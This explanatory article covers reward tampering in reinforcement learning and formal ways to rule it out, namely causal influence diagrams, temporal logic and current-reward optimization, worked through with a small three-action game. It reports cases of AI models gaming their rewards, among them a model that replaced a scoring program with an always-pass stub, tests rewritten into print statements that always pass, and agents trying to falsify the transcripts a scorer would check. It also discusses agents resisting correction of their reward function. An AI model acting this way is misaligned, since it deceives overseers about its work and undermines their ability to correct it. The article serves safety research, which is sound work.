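# Causal influence diagrams and temporal logic as ways to specify that an agent does not tamper with its reward

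## What counts as reward tampering, and what could a rule against it say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward that it receives as it acts. Designers try to set up the reward so that an agent that maximizes it will also do the intended task. An agent tampers with its reward when it raises the number by interfering with the code that computes it or the information that reaches that code. Two formal languages offer ways to state a rule against this. A causal influence diagram is a graph of what an agent's choices can affect, and it can show whether the agent might gain by tampering. Temporal logic, a standard notation in computer-aided verification, expresses what must or must not happen during a run.

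### Implemented and intended reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. A reward function gives the reward Rₜ for each state Sₜ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

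In practice, the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, which an agent may find a way to reach. Textbook models of reinforcement learning leave this out by treating the function as fixed mathematics outside the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) puts the program inside the model. The paper distinguishes the implemented reward function, which computes the reward the agent actually receives, from the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers want done. At time t, the agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and θₜ stands for the settings of the implemented function. The agent's actions or a user's updates can change θₜ from one step to the next, while the settings of the intended function stay fixed.

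Designers assume, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold and that the implemented reward function will then match the intended one, at least eventually. For instance, they assume that nobody edits the source code or interferes with the human feedback that trains the function. Reward function tampering means influencing the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward.

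Tampering in this sense is different from changing the reward function. In the grid game that Everitt and colleagues use as their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The implemented function at first rewards rocks by mistake, and a user standing on one of the tiles corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that walks around the user leaves the function unchanged, but this counts as tampering because the designers were relying on the visit. An agent that visits the user changes the function and does nothing wrong. A rule that the reward function must never change would therefore allow the tampering and forbid the correction. It would also be impossible to identify tampering from a Markov decision process alone, because someone must first declare which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions it depends on.

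A reward function rarely has direct access to the facts that matter to the task, so it works from sensor readings or other reports, and its designers assume some relation between the facts and the reports. Input tampering changes that relation beyond its intended range while leaving the reward function's code unchanged. Some variation within the range is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Taping a picture in front of a camera is also input tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, because the change that matters is in how the image relates to the task-relevant facts. Input tampering is harder to test for than tampering with the code, because one can feed any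 string of bits to a reward function and check the output, but one cannot feed states of the world to a camera in the same way.

Gaming a badly written reward function is a different failure, in which the code and its inputs work as built but the design is at fault. In Boat Race, another grid game, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on this game. The models settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward reached about 22, while a hidden score for the intended behaviour ended near 0, against a maximum of about 50. In the study's Tomato Watering game, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, averaged an observed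 reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. That gap fits input tampering, but the prompts didn't describe the task, so it is weak evidence that the model understood what the bucket did.

The line between gaming and reward tampering is a little unclear in the literature. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. The two do overlap, since an agent that supplies false readings to intact code is exploiting code that cannot detect them. Still, the car with the GPS bug has altered the link between the world and the reward function's input, while the agent in Boat Race has altered nothing. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, uses "reward hacking" to cover both gaming and tampering, so figures for reward hacking can be a poor guide to tampering. For example, Gray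 Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the reward-hacking rate of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, but that is the share of runs with cheating of any kind.

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that is now out of date. When the evaluation group METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to solve programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the scoring program with a stub that always reported success. This is one of several such cases in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, but METR believes it learned this behaviour in training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reward was at stake. Researchers gave a model write access to its own tests during reinforcement learning, and the model replaced the checks with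 print statements that always pass. The researchers built the set-up to make such behaviour easy to observe, and say that production systems do not usually look like this.

Tampering has been rare where researchers have measured it in more demanding conditions. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and some then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, in under one percent of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as a striking result from an artificial training regime. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 case that involved both types of tampering. OpenAI agents looked for ways to interfere with a benchmark's automated scorer and to falsify the transcripts that they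 wrongly believed it would check.

### A game with three actions

A cut-down version of the rocks-and-diamonds game is small enough to work through by hand. There are one diamond, one rock and a goal area, and both objects start outside the goal. The agent takes three actions in a row, each from the same list of four:

- "diamond" pushes the diamond into the goal;
- "rock" pushes the rock into the goal;
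- "flip" reverses the sign of the rock's reward;
- "wait" does nothing.

Pushing an object that is already in the goal has no effect. After each action, the agent receives +1 if the diamond is in the goal, plus the rock's current value if the rock is in the goal. The rock's value starts at −1, and each flip reverses its sign. The intended reward function is the same except that the rock's value is always −1. The implemented function therefore matches the intended one at first, and continues to match it as long as the agent never chooses "flip".

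| Plan | Observed reward after each action | Observed total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond, wait, wait | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| diamond, flip, rock | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 | 2 |
| diamond, rock, flip | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 | 1 |
| diamond, wait, flip | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |

Without tampering, the agent earns 3 under either reward function. The plan (diamond, flip, rock) earns an observed reward of 4, because the rock counts as +1 instead of −1 when it enters the goal after the flip. Under the intended function, the last step is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the plan's total is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Tampering therefore raises the observed reward by a third and lowers the intended reward by a third.

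There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 plans, and this is the only one that reaches 4. A total of 4 requires a diamond in the goal after the first action and a reward of 2 at the end, which requires both objects in the goal with the sign reversed. That leaves one flip and one rock for the last two actions. If the rock goes in before the flip, the agent loses a point at the second action and the total falls back to 3. A flip earns nothing by itself, as the last row of the table shows, and helps here only because it prepares for the rock.

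### Three readings of "do not tamper"

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that if a reward function includes a penalty for tampering, the version the agent has modified might no longer impose it. The prohibition therefore has to come from outside the reward function, and it matters a good deal what it prohibits.

The simplest rule against reward tampering is that the tampering event must not occur. In the three-action game, this permits the 27 of 64 plans that contain no flip, and anyone with a record of the agent's actions can check compliance. The rule does not require the agent to do its task. An agent that pushes the rock in at once and then waits loses a point at every step but does not break the rule. The rule also does not change the agent's objective. An agent will comply as long as it does not know what "flip" does,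 even though its objective favours the plan that earns 4.

Alternatively, the rule can require that the agent have no reason to tamper, meaning that it cannot get more of whatever it maximizes by changing the reward function. In the three-action game, an agent that maximizes observed reward does have a reason, because it can earn 4 by tampering but only 3 without it. If the rock is removed, the reason disappears, since "flip" then reverses a value that never enters the sum. The agent may still flip, however, because the plans (diamond, wait, wait) and (diamond, flip, wait) both earn 3 and its objective favours neither.

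Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method produces an agent that does not intend to affect some protected part of the world, which they distinguish from an agent that tries not to influence it and from one that tries to keep it constant. Side effects remain possible, so the method is safe only if the protected part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They regard reward tampering as a typical problem of this kind. That seems plausible for source code on a remote machine, but less so for a game in which one of four buttons reverses a sign. They have no general way to prove stability, which they call an open challenge.

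The strictest reading is that the agent's choices make no difference to the reward function, including choices it could have made but didn't. The three-action game violates this requirement even when the agent plays honestly, because the rock's value would have been different if the agent had chosen "flip". The only way to meet the requirement is to disconnect the button. The reward function may still change for reasons that don't depend on the agent, such as a user reversing the sign after the second action regardless of what the agent had done.

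Taken literally, a no-difference rule would also forbid the agent from visiting a user who corrects its reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a version that avoids this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not shape it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as settling which career to reward. If the parents are sure to agree, the child learns the answer by asking either of them, but if the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing whom to ask.

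A rule that only stops the agent from influencing its reward function on average would not be enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. One reward function rewards a win for white and the other a win for black, and the agent normally gets the one that matches its colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two functions without changing the colours, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function is still equally likely, so the agent has not influenced its reward function in expectation. Yet it will choose the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

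### Diagrams and traces

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes and arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, round chance nodes for other facts about the world, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may causally influence another, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when it chooses. In the three-action game, some paths from the first action to the later rewards run through the positions of the diamond and the rock, and others run through the sign of the rock's reward. An agent can have a reason to influence the sign only if the sign lies on a path from its action to a reward. The graph alone does not contain the totals 4 and 3, which depend on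 the functions and probabilities attached to the nodes. Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of systems that training has optimized for an objective.

A trace is the sequence of labelled states and actions that one run produces. The trace for the plan (diamond, flip, rock) has four positions. In the first, both objects are outside the goal and the agent chooses "diamond". In the second, the diamond is in the goal and the agent chooses "flip". In the third, the diamond is still in the goal, the sign is reversed, and the agent chooses "rock". In the fourth, both objects are in the goal, the sign is still reversed, and the run is over. The labels come from a labelling function, which maps states and actions to atomic statements such as "the rock is in the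 goal". A formula can use only those statements, so if no label marks the flip or its effect, no formula can forbid the flip. A trace covers only one run, so it contains no information about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic statements using "not", "and", "or" and operators for time. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) lists the four main time operators with their conventional letters. The examples below apply them from the first position of two traces of the game.

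| Operator | Meaning | Example | diamond, flip, rock | diamond, wait, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (G) | holds at every position | always: the rock is outside the goal | false | true |
| eventually (F) | holds at least once | eventually: the sign is reversed | true | false |
| next (X) | holds at the next position | next: the diamond is in the goal | true | true |
| until (U) | the second statement holds at some point, and the first holds up to then | the rock is outside the goal until the sign is reversed | true | false |

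The "until" example is false for honest play, even though the rock stays outside throughout, because "until" requires the sign reversal to happen eventually. People often make mistakes about such details. Greenman and colleagues tested students and 29 researchers with experience of LTL, and found that both groups made similar errors. Errors were most frequent when participants turned an English sentence into a formula, which is what someone writing a rule against tampering has to do.

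The meaning of "next" matters for any task that ends. Logicians traditionally interpret LTL over infinite traces, but *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) works with a variant for finite traces, which has the same syntax but temporal operators that behave differently. Because the last position of a finite trace has nothing after it, *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses two "next" operators. Strong next is false at the last position because it requires another position to follow, while weak next is true there whatever statement it is applied to. Suppose a designer of the three-action game writes "always, at the next position, the sign is unreversed". Honest play satisfies this rule if "next" is weak, but every run, including honest play, violates it if "next" is strong.

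## How does a causal influence diagram show that an agent has no reason to tamper?

A causal influence diagram shows that an agent has no reason to tamper if no chain of arrows runs from a decision node, through the reward function, to a utility node. This holds however capable the agent is and whatever numbers belong to the arrows in the diagram. If there is such a chain, the diagram alone cannot show whether the agent has a reason to tamper.

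### From a diagram to a model

To calculate anything, one needs to know how each variable depends on the variables that point to it, which the arrows alone don't specify. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues add this information in what they call a structural causal influence model. It consists of:

- a causal influence diagram;
- a background variable for each node, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
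- a function for each node other than the decisions, giving the node's value from its background variable and its parents, meaning the nodes with arrows into it;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

A decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which serves as that function. The policy and the values of the background variables then determine all other variables.

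The three-action game fits this form if the agent picks its whole plan in a single decision at the start. (*Agent Incentives* treats the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process the same way.) The diagram then has four nodes: a decision node for the plan, a chance node for the positions of the two objects over the run, a chance node for the sign of the rock's reward over the run, and a utility node for the total observed reward. Arrows lead from the plan to both chance nodes, and from both chance nodes to the total. Nothing in the game is random, so the background variables play no part.

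With such a model, we can compute what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value by replacing that variable's function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d. A nested counterfactual sets X to X(d) while the policy still determines the decision. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility in that case.

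*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who can put a lecture online. Suppose the lecturer teaches in person. One can isolate the part of the decision's effect that goes through attendance by asking how the students would do on the test if the lecture stayed in person but attendance were what it would have been online.

### The instrumental control incentive

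An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, its influence on X matters to the utility it obtains through X. In symbols, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

where E is the expected value under that policy and c is what the agent observes when it decides. Everitt and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that the agent could choose how to influence X separately from how it influences everything else. If that separate choice would make a difference to utility, the incentive is present.

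The definition in *Agent Incentives* leaves open whether the inequality has to hold for some d or for every d, as does the full version with proofs. It has to be "some". Carey and colleagues' earlier paper states explicitly that for every optimal policy there must be a possible observation c and an alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. Requiring the inequality for every d would make the definition useless for a policy that doesn't randomize, because one possible value of d is the decision the policy makes anyway. For that d, X(d) is X and the two sides are equal.

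In the three-action game, the only optimal plan is (diamond, flip, rock), which earns 4. Let X be the sign of the rock's reward and let d be any honest plan. If X takes the value it would have under d, the rock counts −1 throughout. The objects still move as they do under the tampering plan, so the total is 2, which is also that plan's intended total. Since 2 differs from 4, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the sign.

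Not every alternative plan shows this. With d = (flip, wait, wait), the rock would also count +1 at the end, and the total would stay at 4. Of the 64 plans, the 36 with an even number of flips bring the total down to 2, and the 28 with an odd number leave it at 4. So even a reading that required a difference for all the other plans would wrongly clear this agent.

Tampering gains the agent 1 point over honest play, which earns 3, but the calculated gap is 2. The gap is larger because the nested counterfactual changes the sign but not the rest of the plan, so the agent still pushes in a rock that costs it a point. An honest agent would have left that rock in place. The calculation can detect a reason to influence the sign, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent gains by tampering.

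The incentive also depends on what the agent can do. An older concept, the value of control, measures how much the agent would gain if it could set a variable to any value. By that standard, as Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. In the three-action game, the agent would earn 5 instead of 4 if the rock's value were +1 from the start, because it could push in both objects without using an action on the flip. Control of the starting value would therefore be worth 1. But the starting value is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather but whose decision doesn't affect it.

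### Why a missing path is enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive.

The incentive cannot exist without a path from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, then either no path leads from the decision to X, or no path leads from X to any utility node. In the first case, a different decision could not have changed X, so X(d) equals X whatever the background variables are, and setting X to X(d) changes nothing. In the second case, a different decision may change X, but changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, U(X(d)) equals U in every possible run, so the two expected values are equal.

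This argument does not require the policy to be optimal, so it also applies to a half-trained agent and would still hold if the agent later became much more capable.

The other direction requires showing that any diagram with a path has some model in which the incentive is present. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) constructs such a model by letting the decision be 0 or 1, having each later node on the path copy the one before it, and setting all other variables to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 would be copied down the path and utility would be 0. Any rule that used only the arrows and cleared more diagrams would therefore be wrong about some model.

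A path means only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the three-action game ended after two actions. The best total would be 2, which the agent earns by pushing in the diamond and leaving the rock outside. The sign of the rock's reward would make no difference, so the agent would have no incentive to influence it. The diagram would still have the same four nodes and four arrows. Taking away the rock also removes the incentive without removing an arrow. Disconnecting the flip button, however, removes the arrow from the plan to the sign, and no choice of functions can then bring the incentive back. Designers can also try to cut the path at its other end, between the reward function and whatever the agent maximizes.

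### The path through a modifiable reward function

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram of a Markov decision process in which the implemented reward function can change. It has one column for each time step. A column contains the state Sₜ, the settings θₜ of the implemented reward function and the reward Rₜ, and every column but the last also contains an action Aₜ. The arrows run as follows:

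- Sₜ and θₜ point to Rₜ.
- Sₜ and Aₜ point to the next state.
- Sₜ, Aₜ and θₜ point to the next settings of the reward function.
- A separate node, for the settings of the intended reward function, also points to those next settings. This lets the diagram include corrections by the user.

With three columns, the first action can affect reward through the state, as the designers intend, along the paths A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. It can also affect reward by changing the reward function, along the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂. That change can carry over to the next step, along the path A₁ → θ₂ → θ₃ → R₃.

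Everitt and colleagues use these paths to derive their Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. The diagram can show only that such a goal is possible. They give one exception, in which the implemented function already assigns the maximum reward to every state, so the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. The agent does have this goal in their rocks-and-diamonds game, where an optimal agent sets the values of both rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collects both.

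The same diagram shows that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on θ₁ or on the settings of the intended reward function, because no arrow leads from an action to either node. θ₁ is already fixed when the agent first acts.

For θ₂ and θ₃, the diagram does not distinguish tampering from legitimate correction. Tampering and a visit to the user for a correction both act along the arrow from A₁ to θ₂. Everitt and colleagues separate the two with a list of permitted pairs of states and actions, which is not part of the graph. A missing path therefore means that the agent has nothing to gain, by way of the reward function, from either tampering or a legitimate correction.

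The two papers also differ on whether an incentive requires a gain. In the tampering paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The formal definition of the instrumental control incentive requires only a difference, which could be a loss. Suppose that a rock worth +1 is already in the goal, and that pushing in a diamond worth 5 jolts a switch that makes the rock count −1. With one action to take, the agent earns 5 − 1 = 4 by pushing and 1 by waiting, so it pushes. It would earn 6 if the push didn't jolt the switch, so the incentive is formally present even though changing the switch reduces the agent's reward. Negative results still hold, because a missing path rules out both gains and losses.

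Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's own later actions. For example, opening the curtains lets a person see the weather, which affects how warm they are only through the coat they then choose. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, Everitt and colleagues argue, the agent's only possible goal for that variable is to make it more informative about something else. This is less worrying than a goal to corrupt the variable, but the agent could still seek information by harmful means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user.

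The model also assumes that the agent acts in the same environment where its rewards are computed, as happens when an agent learns during deployment. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form to training on data gathered beforehand, but they leave the details for later work.

### Errors in the diagram

All of this depends on the arrows being right. A missing arrow is much worse than an unnecessary one, because it can hide a path and make a dangerous system look safe. An unnecessary arrow can create a path that keeps the diagram from ruling out a reason to tamper, even when the agent has none.

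Carey gives a small example of a mistake in a diagram that watching the agent would never reveal. A decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies it, and utility is W + D. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 2. With W held at 0, utility falls to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W. Suppose someone leaves out the arrow from W to utility and writes the utility as 2 × D. Under any policy, the two models give the same values for all three variables. But the second model has no path from D to utility through W, so it has no instrumental control incentive on W. To tell the models apart, someone would have to change W directly and see whether utility changed.

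An engineer who doesn't realize that the agent can write to the folder with the scoring code will draw a diagram with no arrow from the agent's actions to that code. In METR's tests, the o3 model replaced a scoring program, which would have been impossible according to such a diagram.

People who agree about the physical facts may still disagree about what to call the decision and the utility. Carey's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is an agent that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent's utility is the reward itself, it may have an incentive to influence the next state, since the reward depends on that state. But one could instead treat only the component that picks the action as the agent, and the estimate as its utility. Its effect on the next state then becomes a side effect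 and the incentive disappears, although the machine is the same and any harm it does through the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. A claim that an agent has no incentive to tamper therefore needs an argument that its utility node is the right one.

A fixed diagram is also poorly suited to relationships that change during a run, a limitation that *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. For example, an agent might write a program that gives it access to a computer it couldn't reach before. Someone drawing the diagram in advance would have to include every arrow that might appear. For a very capable agent in an open environment, that could mean an arrow from its actions to nearly everything, so the criterion would rule out very little. Carey suggests that a tree of possible histories might suit such cases better, but graphical criteria for trees are future work.

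### Side effects and strength

The instrumental control incentive covers only influence that affects utility, so it leaves out side effects. If, in the game without a rock, pushing in the diamond always bumped the switch, every optimal plan would reverse the sign, yet there would be no instrumental control incentive on the sign.

Carey defines another concept, the impact incentive, for cases like this one. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy, such as waiting. A diagram allows for this incentive whenever the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from the variable to the utility. Fewer diagrams therefore rule out an impact incentive than rule out an instrumental control incentive. In the diagram with a modifiable reward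 function, cutting the arrows from θₜ to the rewards would remove the instrumental control incentive on θ₂, but an impact incentive would still be possible.

One response to side effects is to penalize the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. The penalty makes the agent's utility depend on the variable, which creates a new instrumental control incentive. The agent now has a reason to keep the variable at its baseline. If the variable is the reward function, the agent could have a reason to resist a user's correction.

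The graphical test also does not measure how strong an incentive is. A path through the reward function looks the same whether the agent stands to gain a thousandth of a point or a million points. To measure the difference, one needs the functions. Even with them, the definition is hard to test, because it compares a run as it happened with a version of the same run in which one variable came out as it would have under another decision, and no experiment can observe both. In the three-action game the rules are known, so one can calculate the answer. For a real system, Carey thinks that researchers will need either extra assumptions about which variables are independent or new definitions that are easier to test. It is also unknown how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

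The method is most useful when people know which things can affect which, but not by how much. An agent's designers are sometimes in that position, because they choose its objective and some of its connections to the world. If they had plenty of experimental data, they might be able to compute the properties they care about without the diagram.

### Agents that decide more than once

The theorem covers only one decision, but the diagram behind Claim 1 has an action at each step. Combining the actions into a single plan, as in the three-action game, lets the theorem apply, but the diagram then no longer shows which action carries the incentive. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the existing results as limited to one agent and one decision, and expresses the hope that a framework of causal games will help generalize them.

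Carey's 2024 thesis extends the criterion to a single agent that makes many decisions. An incentive at one decision can then depend on what the agent does at the others. In his example, an agent enters two digits to open a lock whose combination is 9, 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever comes next. Similarly, in the three-action game, the agent has an incentive on the sign at its middle action if it plays "diamond" first and "rock" last, but not if its last action is "wait", because the rock then never enters the goal.

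Carey distinguishes four kinds of incentive at a given decision, according to whether the incentive is present for every policy, for every optimal policy, for at least one optimal policy, or for at least one policy of any quality. The last kind is the weakest, because each of the others implies it. He then proves that a single check can rule out all four. One keeps the decision of interest, turns every other decision into a chance node, and looks for a path as before. If there is no path, none of the four kinds is present. The check works because a chance node can have any function, including any rule that the agent might have followed at that point. For the three stronger kinds, finding a path still does not prove that the incentive is present.

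A path can now run through the agent's own later actions. In the tampering diagram, if the second action depends on θ₂, the reward function in force when the agent takes it, there is a path A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. This path would remain even if every reward were calculated with the original reward function, because changing the function would still change what the agent does next.

When each action serves whatever reward function is in force at the time, Everitt and colleagues draw the agent as several decision-makers, one for each step, with different utilities. Neither the original theorem nor Carey's extension covers such a diagram, so they argue instead from the more basic principle that a variable can affect only what is downstream of it, and from explicit assumptions about which arrows are absent.

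Carey leaves open the general case with several agents, and thinks a criterion for it could rule out more incentives than the single-agent criterion in some cases and fewer in others. If the other agents are in equilibrium, so that none could do better by changing its policy alone, their behaviour is more restricted than that of chance nodes, which might allow more incentives to be ruled out. But if another agent knows the first one's policy and responds to it, the two policies can influence each other in a way that no arrow in the diagram shows. An incentive could then exist even without the path that the single-agent criterion requires.

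## Does judging plans by the current reward function remove the reason to tamper?

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing from having a more generous one later. Under some assumptions, this removes a standard agent's reason to tamper, but how the agent treats its reward function still depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that it will later act on whatever function it has then, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from a user's correction. If it ignores this, it has no reason to influence the function and may change it by accident.

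### One change to the objective

At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the plan with the largest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ),

where the sum runs over the future steps t = k + 1, …, m. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent instead maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ).

The agent now scores every predicted state with θₖ, the settings in force when it chooses. It cannot influence those settings because they already exist when it acts. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

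Suppose again that the agent in the three-action game picks its whole plan at the start, when the rock counts −1. The implemented function is correct at that point, so each plan's score now equals its intended total, which is 2 for (diamond, flip, rock) and 3 for (diamond, wait, wait). Later values of the sign no longer enter the sum, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the sign.

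To plan this way, the agent must be able to find out what reward a state would get before reaching it. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents observe only the reward for the state they are in. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the settings of its reward function and doesn't have to infer them.

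In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid game where movable words spell out the reward rule. The rule at first rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can push a word so that rocks count instead. A standard agent soon learned to push the word. An agent that used the current rule left the word alone. It received less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. This agent learned separate estimates for diamonds and rocks, and the current rule determined which it maximized, so it could switch to collecting rocks if it accidentally moved the word.

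### Two ways to predict later actions

The agent chooses its first action to optimize θ₁, its second to optimize θ₂, and so on. If the reward function changes, the agent may undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent and give two algorithms, which differ in whether the agent takes the inconsistency into account.

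When an agent ignores time-inconsistency, it plans as if all its later actions will serve the current reward function, θₖ. For each policy it could follow from now on, it predicts the resulting states, scores them with θₖ and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step, it repeats this with whatever reward function is then in place. It never has to predict what its reward function will be.

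An agent that considers time-inconsistency does have to predict this, and it plans backwards from the end of the run. For every combination of state and reward function it might have at the last decision, it works out which action it would take. It then moves to the decision before. For each action available there, it predicts the next state and reward function, looks up what it would do in that situation, and scores the outcome with the reward function it would have at the earlier decision. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

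In the three-action game, both agents start with "diamond", the only first action that can lead to a total of 3. At the second step, the diamond is in the goal and the rock still counts −1. The table gives each agent's total for the whole run, including the point already earned.

| Second action | Third action that the considering agent predicts | Considering agent's total | Ignoring agent's total |
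|---|---|---|---|
| wait | anything but "rock" | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| diamond (no effect) | anything but "rock" | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| flip | rock | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| rock | any | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

The considering agent strictly prefers "wait" to "flip". After a flip, it would choose its third action using a reward function that rewards rocks, so it would push the rock in, which loses a point under the reward function in force at the second step. The agent leaves the sign alone because the sign can still affect the reward through the agent's later action.

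For the ignoring agent, "wait" and "flip" are both worth 3. It assumes that its third action will follow the current reward function, under which it would leave the rock outside whatever the sign says. Its objective therefore gives it no reason to choose or avoid flipping. If it flips, its third action follows the new function instead, and it pushes in the rock. The result is (diamond, flip, rock), the run that a standard agent chooses on purpose. An ignoring agent that chose among its three best actions with equal probability would produce this run one time in three.

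At the third step, the considering agent is also indifferent to flipping, because no later action remains for a flip to affect. It may therefore play (diamond, wait, flip). The flip does no damage, but it breaks a rule that the agent must never flip.

### Indifference in general

A tie-breaking rule could prevent the accidental flip. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) lets an agent modify itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, since a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. An ignoring agent with this rule would not flip. However, it would have to recognize which actions change its reward function, which its planning doesn't otherwise require. If two routes were equally good, the rule could also make the agent take the one that avoids a user who would correct the function.

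Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that indifference to self-modification is a general feature of ignoring agents. Their model lets an agent choose a new policy or utility function for itself at every step. An ignoring agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step. It predicts its later actions from its current policy, and in this model neither the environment nor the utility function responds to the modification, so the agent predicts the same future under both policies. The actual futures may be very different, and the agent could damage itself badly without expecting any loss.

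They also prove that if a considering agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would do worse after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting that policy would have a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original one, and an agent that has acted optimally so far would not do it.

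This guarantee is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It applies only to situations that the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are modifications and what they do, so an agent that doesn't know what the flip button does can still press it by mistake.

### What has to be true of the reward function

For the diagram of a modifiable reward function, Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows:

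- The implemented reward function is private, meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world. This fails if other people or programs can read it. The agent might then change the function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.
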